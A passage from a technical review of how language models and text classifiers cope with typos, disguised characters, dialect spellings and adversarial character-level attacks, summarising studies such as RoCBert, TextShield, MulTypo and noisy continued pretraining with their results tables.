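A contrastive loss, like the one Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used for search queries, then trains the model to represent each sentence and its damaged copy similarly. It divides every similarity by 0.01 before taking the exponential, so a similarity of 0.90 has about 148 times the weight of 0.85. BERT's usual task of predicting hidden words contributes an equal share of the total loss. Neither part needs labels, so Su and colleagues could train on two terabytes of text, whereas their smallest fine-tuning task has only 2,000 examples.

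RoCBert also receives vectors for each character's sound and shape. A character's sound vector is the sum of the vectors for its pinyin letters. Like Belinkov and Bisk's averaged letters, this ignores order, so 二 (er) and 热 (re) have the same sound vector. An image network produces the shape vector from a 32×32-pixel picture of the character. A preliminary training stage gives characters that look alike similar shape vectors, and makes the vectors of a split character's halves add up to roughly the whole character's vector.

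An early layer of the model combines the sound vector $p$ and the shape vector $v$ with its own current vector $h$ for the character:

$$h' = \frac{w_1 h + w_2 p + w_3 v}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

The weights depend on the context, so the model can rely more on sound where a character makes no sense.

### Results under attack

Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and five other Chinese models on clean text. ChineseBERT is the most useful comparison because it also has sound and shape inputs but was not trained on damaged text. Each cell in the table gives ChineseBERT's accuracy, then RoCBert's. The TextFooler attack replaces important words with similar ones, and the Argot attack was designed for Chinese.

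| Task | Clean | RoCBert's own damage | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.0 / 91.5 | 60.1 / 81.6 | 65.7 / 83.1 | 47.8 / 68.4 |
| News titles | 57.7 / 58.6 | 55.7 / 57.1 | 51.0 / 52.1 | 50.3 / 52.2 |
| Question matching | 73.8 / 75.5 | 72.6 / 74.1 | 57.9 / 63.0 | 52.4 / 62.2 |
| Keywords | 81.8 / 83.8 | 78.7 / 82.6 | 61.3 / 69.3 | 53.8 / 63.1 |
| Language inference | 81.4 / 81.3 | 72.3 / 74.1 | 52.9 / 60.0 | 47.2 / 55.2 |

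RoCBert's average lead is one point on clean text, six on text damaged the way its pretraining text was, and ten under Argot. Its robustness therefore carried over to attacks that search for a model's weak points, even though its pretraining involved no such search. The result is weaker evidence of robustness to new kinds of change, because the attacks probably still rely on the synonyms, look-alikes and sound-alikes used in pretraining.

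Su and colleagues also fine-tuned the best competing model for each task on text altered by the same attack used in the test. RoCBert did about as well without this fine-tuning, and combining the two methods worked better still. Running a spell-checker first helped only slightly and sometimes made results worse.

RoCBert's accuracy was 87.1 per cent on abusive messages and advertisements from a chat service, about 90 per cent of which users had disguised. The best rival model's accuracy was 85.9 per cent, but the test set had only about 400 messages, so the difference could be due to chance. All the models had also trained on such messages, which probably narrowed the gap.

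To find out which parts of the design mattered, Su and colleagues trained reduced versions on a million texts and tested them on news titles.

| Version | Clean | Own damage | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4 | 52.2 | 44.6 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 54.6 | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| Without predicting hidden words | 55.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 |
| Without sound vectors | 54.7 | 51.2 | 42.1 |
| Without shape vectors | 53.4 | 51.2 | 41.9 |
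| Subword tokens for pinyin and other non-Chinese text | 55.4 | 48.6 | 35.7 |

Removing the contrastive loss lowered the score under Argot by eleven points, while removing sound or shape information lowered it by less than three points each. Using subword tokens did almost as much harm as removing the contrastive loss, probably because changing one letter in "kebi" breaks it into different tokens. In Zhuang and Zuccon's search experiments, training on typos also helped more than using a character-based encoder.

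These short runs probably exaggerate the value of the contrastive loss. ChineseBERT, which went through full pretraining without it, scored 50.3 on the same task under the Argot attack, only two points below the full RoCBert.

The kind of damage also mattered. When Su and colleagues replaced the damaged copies with copies that differed only through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, the training rarely helped against attacks.

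### TextShield: translating disguised Chinese into plain Chinese

Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, repair the text before a classifier reads it. Spelling correction is harder in Chinese than in English because Chinese has no spaces between words, and a wrong character often becomes apparent only within a word. Li and colleagues therefore treat the repair as translation. They generated two million pairs of disguised and original texts for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography, and trained a translation model to minimise

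$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(\tilde{x},x)\in D}\log p_\theta(x\mid\tilde{x})$$

where $D$ is the set of pairs, $\tilde{x}$ the disguised text and $x$ the original.

The disguises were inserted characters, pinyin, split characters, traditional characters in place of simplified ones, look-alikes and sound-alikes. Over 98 per cent of the real disguised texts that Li and colleagues examined fit one of these six kinds. The kinds overlap. Li and colleagues' example of a look-alike, which replaces 赌 in 赌博 (dǔbó, "gambling") with 堵 ("block"), is also a sound-alike, since both characters are pronounced dǔ.

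The classifier that follows the translator also uses separate vectors for meaning, sound and shape, so it can recognise some disguises that the translator misses. The table gives results for a convolutional abuse classifier. The second column of figures covers real abusive texts with up to three disguises. The attacker could query the whole system, including any repair step.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean text | Disguised abuse caught | Success rate of the attack |
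|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.0% | 86.0% |
| Ready-made corrector (Pycorrector) | 84% | 50.6% | 83.0% |
| Sound and shape vectors | 87% | 73.2% | 62.2% |
| Translation | 87% | 86.9% | 37.5% |
| Both | 88% | 92.0% | 21.9% |

Translation helped more than the sound and shape vectors. Combining them worked best and did not lower accuracy on clean text. The translator repaired generated disguises better than real ones, cutting the word error rate from 19.8 to 5.1 per cent on generated abuse and from 29.2 to 12.2 per cent on abuse that users had disguised. In the real texts, it undid more than 60 per cent of the insertions but fewer than 20 per cent of the sound-alikes in abusive messages. Sound-alikes are harder to spot than inserted symbols because they are ordinary characters that could belong in the text.

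All the real disguised texts in this test were abusive, so a classifier that treated any disguise as abuse would also have scored well. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with the language model GPT-4o-mini. After fine-tuning on ten disguised examples, the share of abuse it caught rose from 59 to 98 per cent for split characters and from 51 to 99 per cent for words shortened to their pinyin initials. But the share of harmless text it wrongly flagged also rose, from 2.7 to 30.6 per cent, and using forty examples did not reduce it.

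The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to answer "toxic" more often. In a manual check, it misinterpreted 43 to 74 per cent of the disguised texts, depending on the disguise. For pinyin initials, putting examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning raised detection nearly as much, to 92 per cent, with only 4.0 per cent false alarms. A newer benchmark, *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), focuses on how language models moderate text with shape-based disguises.

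### READIN: errors that people typed and spoke

Si and colleagues wanted ordinary errors rather than deliberate ones. Three people, each using different pinyin software, retyped every test sentence at or above a minimum speed without correcting their mistakes. Speakers from different parts of China also read the sentences aloud in their own accents, and a commercial program transcribed the recordings. In one recording, 花 (huā, "flower") became 画 (huà, "picture") because of the speaker's tone. Depending on the task, 17 to 19 per cent of the characters in the typed versions differed from the originals, as did 13 to 31 per cent in the spoken versions.

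Si and colleagues doubled the training data by adding copies with random sound-alikes. One task was to decide whether two customer questions mean the same thing. The table gives the accuracy of MacBERT, a Chinese version of BERT, on each kind of pair, followed by the mean of the two.

| Test sentences | Training | Paraphrases | Other pairs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean only | 80.0 | 62.1 | 71.1 |
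| Clean | With sound-alikes | 77.9 | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| Typed | Clean only | 48.3 | 76.8 | 62.6 |
| Typed | With sound-alikes | 53.2 | 74.4 | 63.8 |
| Spoken | Clean only | 26.7 | 87.9 | 57.3 |
| Spoken | With sound-alikes | 45.4 | 75.7 | 60.6 |

Errors reduce the number of characters that two questions share, and the model then tends to answer that they differ. This lowers accuracy on paraphrases and raises it on other pairs. A model can therefore improve on noisy paraphrases simply by answering "same" more often, although Si and colleagues treat such an improvement as a sign of robustness. Mean accuracy across both kinds of pair accounts for this, and by that measure the training recovered only 15 per cent of the lost accuracy on typed sentences and 24 per cent on spoken ones. A second model, RoBERTa-wwm, recovered 1 and 8 per cent and lost two points on clean text.

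In reading comprehension, the same training lowered RoBERTa-wwm's share of exact answers from 69.8 to 59.3 per cent on clean questions and from 60.8 to 53.0 per cent on typed ones.

The training noise may have differed too much from the real errors. The random program often changed one character inside a word, while people tended to enter a wrong word. Two judges who compared the two kinds of noise found the typed errors more plausible 87.5 per cent of the time. Random sound-alikes also don't cover most errors that begin with wrong pinyin. The random sound-alikes are closer to accent errors, which may be why the training helped more with speech.

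A model with pinyin-based tokens gained more from the training than an otherwise similar subword model. Its accuracy on spoken paraphrases rose by 7.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the subword model, and its accuracy on clean paraphrases fell by 0.3 points, compared with 6.1. These figures cover only paraphrases, so some of the gain could again come from answering "same" more often.

Commercial correction software recovered 18 per cent of the BLEU lost to typing errors in translation into English, but almost nothing on spoken input. Speech recognisers tend to replace misrecognised words with likely ones, which leaves few visible errors to correct.

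### Korean syllable blocks

Korean writing combines alphabetic letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. The word 감기 (gamgi, "a cold") has two blocks, and the first contains the letters for g, a and m. Dropping the m gives 가기 (gagi, "going"), which is also well-formed Korean. Typing the letters in the wrong order can break up the block and leave loose jamo in the text. The jamo is the natural unit for typos because a program that edits only whole blocks would not account for individual letters or their places in the block.

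In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Korean text with disguises based on sound, shape, foreign scripts, reordered syllables and inserted symbols. They made three versions of each of 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, combining two to four kinds of disguise. The table gives F1 scores for two existing toxicity classifiers after fine-tuning.

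| Fine-tuned on | XLM-R, plain text | XLM-R, disguised | RoBERTa, plain text | RoBERTa, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 95.1 | 53.7 | 91.9 | 70.0 |
| Disguised text | 96.3 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 | 92.7 | 86.9 |

Training on disguised text greatly improved detection and did not lower the scores on plain text. The neutral sentences were disguised too, so a classifier couldn't treat disguise as a sign of toxicity. This may explain why it avoided the false alarms that Yang and colleagues saw. The same rules produced the training and test disguises, so the experiment does not test transfer to disguises made by other rules.

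*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tested how accidental typos affect four language models' accuracy on exam questions, but did not train the models on noise. Accuracy fell by up to ten points when a quarter of the syllables contained errors. Running the questions through a Korean grammar corrector beforehand lowered all four models' accuracy on questions with substituted jamo.

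A small classifier can detect typos from a model's internal vectors. After training on three kinds of jamo error, it rated questions with a fourth kind as more suspicious than clean ones 84 to 99 per cent of the time. The system then prompts the model to reason step by step about suspicious questions. This raised accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning also helps with clean questions. When the models reasoned about every question, the accuracy gap between clean questions and those with substituted jamo widened for three of the four models.

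*KOMBO* (2026) compares ways of representing Korean words. Models that read jamo or single characters lost accuracy more gradually than subword models as random typos increased, but these models, too, were trained without noise.

### Arabic and Tibetan

In Arabic, dots distinguish many letters that otherwise have the same shape, and optional marks called diacritics show short vowels. Typos and attacks can alter either kind of mark. *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) examines text that people can still understand even though some letters are missing their dots.

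Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five models that classify the sentiment of tweets. Adding diacritics lowered the accuracy of some by as much as 92 per cent. The original tweets contained none, so the models could not learn about them during fine-tuning, and deleting all diacritics would have completely undone this attack. Training on attacked texts made the models more robust overall, but character-level noise remained difficult.

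Attacks on Tibetan text models replace whole syllables. In one example from *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (2024), an attack changed a classifier's label for a news title from education, with 93 per cent confidence, to economics, with 97 per cent. *TSCheater* (2024) chooses replacements from a database of syllables that look alike, and includes the first robustness benchmark for Tibetan. Both papers test models under attack but do not train them to resist it.

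## Large language models: tolerance of typos and further training on noise

Most of the models described so far learned one task from labelled examples, to which their developers could add errors. A large language model instead responds to a typed question or instruction without any training for that task. Its tolerance of typos therefore has to come from the text it learned from or from extra training before anyone uses it.

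### One typo in every ten words

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* measures how well these models tolerate typos, using a generator called MulTypo. The generator replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, drops a letter, adds one or swaps two adjacent ones. It swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands, because such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It covers 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout.

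MulTypo picks a word $w$ of $|w|$ letters with probability

$$p(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{w'}\sqrt{|w'|}}$$

so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter word. Within a word, it favours the middle and the end. It never changes numbers, whether they appear as digits or as words.

At least 15 people per language judged whether MulTypo's errors looked natural. On average, English readers accepted 10.0 of 15 sentences with its errors as natural, but only 4.8 of 15 with the same four edits made without regard to the keyboard. The difference was significant in every language except Arabic.

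The tests cover nine models from three families, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions. The five tasks are language inference, reading comprehension, exam questions, school mathematics and translation. Typos appear only in the task's text, not in the instructions. The table shows how much of its average score each tuned model lost when 10 per cent of the words had a typo.

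| Family (billions of parameters) | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their scores, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. The averages may understate the weakest models' losses, because three of the tasks are multiple-choice, where guessing earns a quarter to a third of the points.

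Typos reduced accuracy most on tasks that require reasoning. The Qwen models' accuracy in language inference hardly changed when 10 per cent of the words had typos, but their accuracy in school mathematics fell from about 40 to 27 per cent when 70 per cent of the words did. Putting more worked examples in the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

The paper concludes that models are most robust in English. This holds for Gemma and OLMo, but the Qwen models lost 5.6 per cent in English and only 3.3 per cent in French. Gemma's English score rose by 2 per cent with typos, so differences of a few per cent may be due to chance. Larger losses, such as 17.5 per cent for Qwen in Bengali and 15.8 per cent for OLMo in Russian, are less likely to be.

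The paper's results also suggest that instruction tuning does not protect a model against typos. Tuned models often lost as many points as base models or more. The tuned Gemma models, for example, fell from about 48 to 33 per cent in mathematics when 40 per cent of the words had a typo. The paper warns that tuning may even make models more brittle, but the results do not establish this, because tuned models started from higher scores and so had more points to lose.

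Real misspellings seem to do more harm than MulTypo's. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected corrections from Wikipedia's revision history in several languages and found that such errors lower the performance of multilingual language models. The MulTypo study injected these misspellings into English, German, French and Hindi texts and gave them to the tuned 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The table shows its scores on three of the five tasks.

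| Errors | Reading, 10% of words | Mathematics, 10% | Translation, 10% | Reading, 70% | Mathematics, 70% | Translation, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 74.8 | 46.9 | 35.5 | 56.2 | 12.0 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia misspellings | 73.1 | 53.3 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 16.4 | 22.5 |
| MulTypo | 76.6 | 53.8 | 35.4 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 29.7 |

The paper places MulTypo's effect between those of the other two. Yet across five tasks and three noise levels, MulTypo was the mildest in 12 of 15 comparisons. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, which makes the original harder to recover than a typo does. MulTypo also protects numbers, which may partly explain why it was much milder in mathematics.

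The losses at 10 per cent typos may therefore understate those that human misspellings would cause at the same density. But most people make fewer errors than that, as the counts for Reddit comments and Czech pupils' texts showed.

### Shuffled words and invisible characters

Larger models can understand text with far more damage. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, gave models English school mathematics problems with three kinds of damage:

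- Heavy typos, which combine a deletion, a substitution, a swap and an insertion in the same word, so that "world" can become "w0adl".
- Shuffling, which puts all the letters of a word in random order. "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber" becomes "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi".
- Invisible characters, which follow every visible character. A reader sees nothing unusual, but the tokenizer has to split the text into single letters with meaningless symbols between them.

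Heavy typos and shuffling affect only words of three or more letters, and digits stay intact. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Clean | Heavy typos, 30% of words | Heavy typos, all words | Shuffling, all words | One invisible character after each visible one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 90.4 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
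| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 71.6 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 35.8 | 10.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 90 per cent of the problems even when the letters of every eligible word were shuffled. Zhuo and colleagues call such text almost unreadable to humans, although they did not test this on readers. All the models failed when every word had a heavy typo. Shuffling keeps all of a word's letters, whereas a heavy typo removes one, replaces another and adds a wrong one, leaving less information to recover the word from.

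The models may also have recognised some problems from training instead of reading them. The problems come from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, and the intact digits and short words could be enough to identify one. The MulTypo study added 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, partly because models were less likely to have seen them. The Qwen3 models' accuracy on these also generally fell as typos increased.

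The results of the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest Qwen model in the MulTypo tests, with 8 billion parameters, solved only 14 per cent of the fully shuffled problems. Only much larger models can read shuffled text well. MulTypo also usually makes one edit in a word, whereas a heavy typo makes four. When Zhuo and colleagues applied only one of the four edits, accuracy fell by no more than 40 per cent, even with every eligible word damaged. Deletions did the most harm and insertions the least. The MulTypo averages also include languages such as Bengali, in which models lose more accuracy than in English.

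Tolerance of noise depends on more than model size. With heavy typos in 30 per cent of words, Qwen3-32B did better than Qwen3-235B. Llama 3.1 70B matched Qwen3-32B on that test but solved far fewer shuffled problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 date from 2025, so the table probably understates what the leading models of late 2026 can read.

Zhuo and colleagues also separated the effect of wrong letters from that of unusual tokens by leaving the text intact but making every character its own token. Qwen3-30B still solved 91.4 per cent of the problems, against 94.1 per cent with normal tokens, so for a large model the splitting explains little of the accuracy lost to typos. Smaller models lost much more: Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82.8 to 69.6 per cent and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9 to 24.0 per cent.

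Qwen3-30B usually wrote out a repaired version of a damaged problem before solving it. This helped when the damage was mild. With 30 per cent of the words shuffled, accuracy was 76.0 per cent when the prompt required a repaired version and 68.8 per cent when it forbade one. With heavy typos in half of the words, requiring a repaired version lowered accuracy from 29.5 to 25.3 per cent, because the model often reconstructed the problem wrongly.

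### Further training on damaged text

None of these models is known to have been trained to handle typos. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, added such training without tying it to a specific task. They used continued pretraining, which briefly resumes a language model's original training in predicting the next token, but on new text. In this case, the new text contained character errors.

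Ordinary pretraining on such text would also teach the model to write typos. Kojima and colleagues therefore leave the damaged words out of the prediction targets. For every other word, the target is the set of probabilities that the original model gives after reading the clean text:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in J}\sum_{v} P_{\theta^*}(v \mid \text{clean text before } j)\,\log P_{\theta}(v \mid \text{damaged text before } j)$$

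Here $J$ contains the $N$ tokens that belong to undamaged words, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\theta^*$ stands for the original model's fixed parameters and $\theta$ for the parameters in training. If the training text is "The docotr saw the patient", the model gets no target for "docotr". At "saw", it is trained to give the same probabilities after "The docotr" as the original model gives after "The doctor".

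This is a consistency loss like the one Namysl and colleagues used in named-entity recognition, except that the output for the clean text comes from a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained starts out identical to the frozen copy, so its loss on undamaged documents is already as low as it can be. Training on those documents can only keep the model close to the frozen copy, so any improvement has to come from the damaged ones.

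Half of the documents stay clean. For each of the others, a program draws a noise level between 0 and 1 and damages each word with that probability, so about a quarter of all words have an error. Each damaged word has one letter inserted, deleted or replaced, or two letters swapped. The swapped letters need not be neighbours, so "recorded" can become "cerorded".

Kojima and colleagues trained each of five base models on about 64 million tokens of English web text, using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. They then had the models classify film reviews, with four labelled examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

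| Model | Clean | The four edits from training | Three other edits | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 62.4 / 64.5 | 50.7 / 55.1 | 51.5 / 53.1 | 53.2 / 56.8 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 93.0 / 93.0 | 88.9 / 90.8 | 90.5 / 90.5 | 83.4 / 84.4 |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | 88.1 / 90.0 | 77.1 / 81.7 | 79.6 / 81.5 | 69.8 / 71.7 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 95.2 / 94.9 | 90.8 / 93.6 | 92.3 / 93.7 | 84.3 / 87.6 |
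| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 94.6 / 94.6 | 90.9 / 93.0 | 92.0 / 92.7 | 85.1 / 88.3 |

The other three edits insert a hyphen into a word, capitalise a letter or mask a letter. The human misspellings come from a list covering 7,841 words, and the program replaced words with a misspelling half the time.

Across film reviews and a similar test on news articles, the training raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points on the edits it used, 2.7 on human misspellings and 1.4 on the three other edits. Most of the robustness therefore carried over to real misspellings, but on film reviews the training recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to them. Gains were smaller on two harder tests, in which the models chose among five ratings, and three of the ten results there were slightly worse than before.

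Summaries of damaged news articles also improved for four of the five models. Mistral recovered 4.3 of the 5.0 points it had lost on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary. The test used only 200 articles, so the exact share recovered is uncertain.

The training improved spelling correction less in the stronger models. On sentences from the GitHub Typo Corpus, Pythia's share of perfect corrections rose from 41.7 to 60.5 per cent, while Llama 3's rose only from 82.9 to 84.0. Kojima and colleagues suggest that larger models have already learned from typos in web text which word each misspelling stands for. They trained no model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the gain for a model as tolerant as DeepSeek-V3.1 could be very small. They also trained only base models, so they did not test whether the robustness would survive later instruction tuning. The training changed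 no score by more than 1.1 points on six general English benchmarks without noise.

To show that their objective matters, Kojima and colleagues also trained Llama 3 in the ordinary way, to predict every next token of the noisy text. Its accuracy on clean news fell from 83.3 to 4.3 per cent. But the same training on clean text also lowered accuracy, to 68.9 per cent, a drop they attribute to instability from small training batches. The comparison shows that their objective is stable under these conditions, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary training on noise would perform with better settings.

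### Dialects

Dialect spellings, like typos, can give a model unfamiliar strings of letters, even though they aren't errors. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) tested whether random character noise prepares a model for dialects it has hardly seen. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on five versions of German, Italian and Arabic web text: one clean, one with random character edits, one with sound changes modelled on dialects, one in which the tokenizer split words at random, and one with tokens replaced by random ones.

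They then froze each model and trained a small classifier on its internal vectors, using only examples in the standard language. The tasks included recognising what a user wanted, labelling names and finding the topic of a text. The table gives the mean score on dialect text over three tasks per language, with some tasks scored by accuracy and others by F1.

| Further pretraining | German | Italian | Arabic | All nine |
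|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 46.7 | 59.6 | 48.6 |
| Clean text | 41.4 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Random character edits | 45.2 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 52.9 |
| Dialect-like sound changes | 43.1 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 51.3 |
| Random splitting | 40.8 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| Random tokens | 41.4 | 50.0 | 62.9 | 51.4 |

Random character edits gave the best result in six of the nine combinations of language and task. In one example, a South Tyrolean speaker asks to set an alarm: "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah". The classifier labeled this request as a restaurant booking when it used the original model, but labeled it correctly after training on noise.

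Srivastava and Chiang stress that further pretraining improved the model in 43 of their 45 comparisons. That count includes further pretraining on clean text, which on average produced two-thirds of the gain from training on text with character edits. Character edits added another 1.5 points and were the only kind of noise that clearly beat clean text on average.

Nearly all of that advantage came from German, whose dialects in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling. There was no advantage in Arabic. Llama 2's tokenizer already splits standard Arabic almost into single letters, so a dialect spelling can hardly split a word any further. The Arabic dialects also differ more in vocabulary and grammar, and training on spelling noise does not prepare a model for those differences.

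Imitating the dialects' sounds worked less well than random edits in all three languages. Namysl and colleagues had similarly found little benefit from realistic noise when the test errors came from another source. Random edits expose the model to many more spellings of each word, which may matter more than resemblance to any one dialect.

Srivastava and Chiang also compared the vectors of dialect sentences with those of the same sentences in the standard language. After training with character noise, performance improved most where the two sets of vectors had moved closest together (a correlation of 0.81). After clean training, the improvement was instead related to how much better the model had become at predicting text, but more weakly (a correlation of 0.38). These correlations can't establish the cause, but they fit the idea that training on noise leads a model to treat different spellings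 alike.

In a smaller test with Qwen2-7B, character noise again gave the best dialect results overall, except for name recognition in German and Arabic, where the model without further pretraining remained best.

### Random tokenisation

Since a typo changes how a word splits into tokens, a developer could vary the splitting in training without changing the letters. The word "revolution", normally one token, might appear as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". In the dialect experiment, random splitting did slightly worse than clean text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, report much larger benefits, but mostly on a different problem.

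A Llama model with a billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions about spelling such as which of four words ends in "o", answered 94.0 per cent correctly with normal tokens. When the tokenizer split the same questions at random, accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points. Fine-tuning on random splits removed nearly all of this loss and did not lower accuracy with normal tokens.

They also searched for the most harmful splits, which cut the normally trained model's accuracy to 6.1 per cent, while the most robust of the models trained on random splits kept 69.6 per cent. Their best methods choose evenly among all possible ways of splitting a text. An earlier method, which breaks tokens in two step by step, cannot produce some of those splits and left the model more vulnerable to the search.

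All these questions were spelled correctly, and someone typing into a chat window can't choose how the tokenizer splits the words, so the results are weak evidence about typos. Only one of Steger and colleagues' experiments tested typos directly. They pretrained a very small model, with 50 million parameters, on random splits and tested it on Altıntaş and colleagues' TokSuite questions. Accuracy on questions with keyboard slips rose from 29.3 to 41.5 per cent, but accuracy over all the questions fell from 37.5 to 36.2 per cent. The two keyboard figures match 12 and 17 right answers out of 41, so the gain is only about five questions.

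The small model also became worse at predicting normal text, partly because it had to learn to predict the unusual splits too. Fine-tuning can avoid this by randomly splitting only the input and keeping the answers in normal tokens.

Zhuo and colleagues' test with single-character tokens is another reason to expect random splitting to help large models little. These models already handle correctly spelled text well when it is split in unusual ways, and random splitting does not train them on missing or wrong letters.

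### Noisy instructions

Developers can also add noise at the last stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 instructions and answers. They damaged none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the instructions. They did this in six ways, by misspelling a quarter of the words, removing common function words, or deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words. The tests used the same mixture of damage.

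The gains were mostly small. When every test instruction was damaged on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models trained entirely on damaged instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those trained on clean ones. Llama 3.1 70B gained the most, scoring 72.8 per cent instead of 71.4, and also improved by half a point on clean instructions.

Qwen2.5 7B gained more on a set of reasoning tasks. With every test instruction damaged, it scored 54.9 per cent before instruction tuning, 50.6 after tuning on clean instructions and 54.8 after tuning with half of them damaged. Its scores on clean test instructions were almost the same in all three cases. Tuning on only clean instructions made this model more sensitive to noise, and including damaged ones prevented this.

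This supports the MulTypo study's concern about instruction tuning, but only for one of the four models. The other three scored higher on the damaged reasoning tasks after clean tuning than before it. Alajrami and colleagues report no separate scores for misspelled instructions, so training on instructions with missing or reordered words may have produced the gains.

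## What the training costs on clean text

Alajrami and colleagues' models scored almost the same on clean instructions after training on damaged ones. Belinkov and Bisk's French translation model lost nearly 14 BLEU points on clean text after training on misspellings, while a few classifiers improved slightly after training on errors. Much of the difference comes from how often the errors turn one word into another and how much correctly spelled text remains in the training data.

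### Errors that produce another word

Training on typos can harm a model's performance on clean text when the typos produce real words. Learning that "fomr" means "from" is harmless because "fomr" never occurs in clean text. But suppose a training text contains "from" 1,000 times and "form" 100 times, and a program swaps the middle letters in 2 per cent of each. Then 20 "from"s become "form" and 98 "form"s stay as they are, so 20 of the 118 "form"s in the altered text (17 per cent) mean "from". If the program swaps 10 per cent, the share rises to 53 per cent (100 of 190).

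The rest of the sentence usually shows which word the writer meant. If it fits "form" $c$ times better than "from", and the swap rate is $r$, the share of such "form"s that mean "from" is

$$\frac{10r}{10r + c\,(1-r)}$$

| Swap rate | No help from context ($c=1$) | Context favours "form" ($c=100$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 91% | 9% |

$c$ is very large in "please fill in the form" but close to 1 in "application form London", where "from" would fit about as well. The harm falls mainly on the rarer word because, at a swap rate of 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of the "from"s in training stand for "form". Jones and colleagues describe the same effect in their encodings, where a classifier treats the code shared by "at" and "abet" much like "at" and so does worse on sentences with "abet".

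Karpukhin and colleagues swapped letters in 10 per cent of words, a realistic rate, and never moved the first or last letter, so a four-letter word had only one possible swap. Their translation models lost less than one BLEU point on clean text, which suggests that context usually shows which word was meant or that few words turn into other words when their letters are swapped.

Belinkov and Bisk's middle scrambling is a harsher test. It swaps the two inner letters of a four-letter word about half the time, so spelling no longer helps to distinguish pairs like "from" and "form". Training on this noise lowered the clean score by only 0.1 points in French and 0.5 in German, but by 2.2 in Czech.

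Real misspellings are riskier for accuracy on clean text because many are valid words, including about half of the French ones. Training on Belinkov and Bisk's lists lowered scores on clean text by 13.8 points in French, 9.0 in German and 8.0 in Czech. When Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated this training, the losses were 11.2, 6.9 and 7.7 points. French lost the most both times, as expected if misspellings that are valid words do more harm, although the three lists also differ in size and in who made the errors.

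Ebrahimi and colleagues ruled out any edit that produced a known word. They give the example of German "nacht" (night) and "nackt" (naked). A translation model trained to read "nackt" as a typo for "nacht" could mistranslate "nackt" when the writer meant it.

### Clean sentences, new errors and the noise rate

A model can also do worse on clean text because it has rarely seen correct spelling. For example, Belinkov and Bisk's French translation model trained on text with swapped letters did as well on swapped text as the ordinary model did on clean text, but it scored 3.5 points lower than the ordinary model on clean text.

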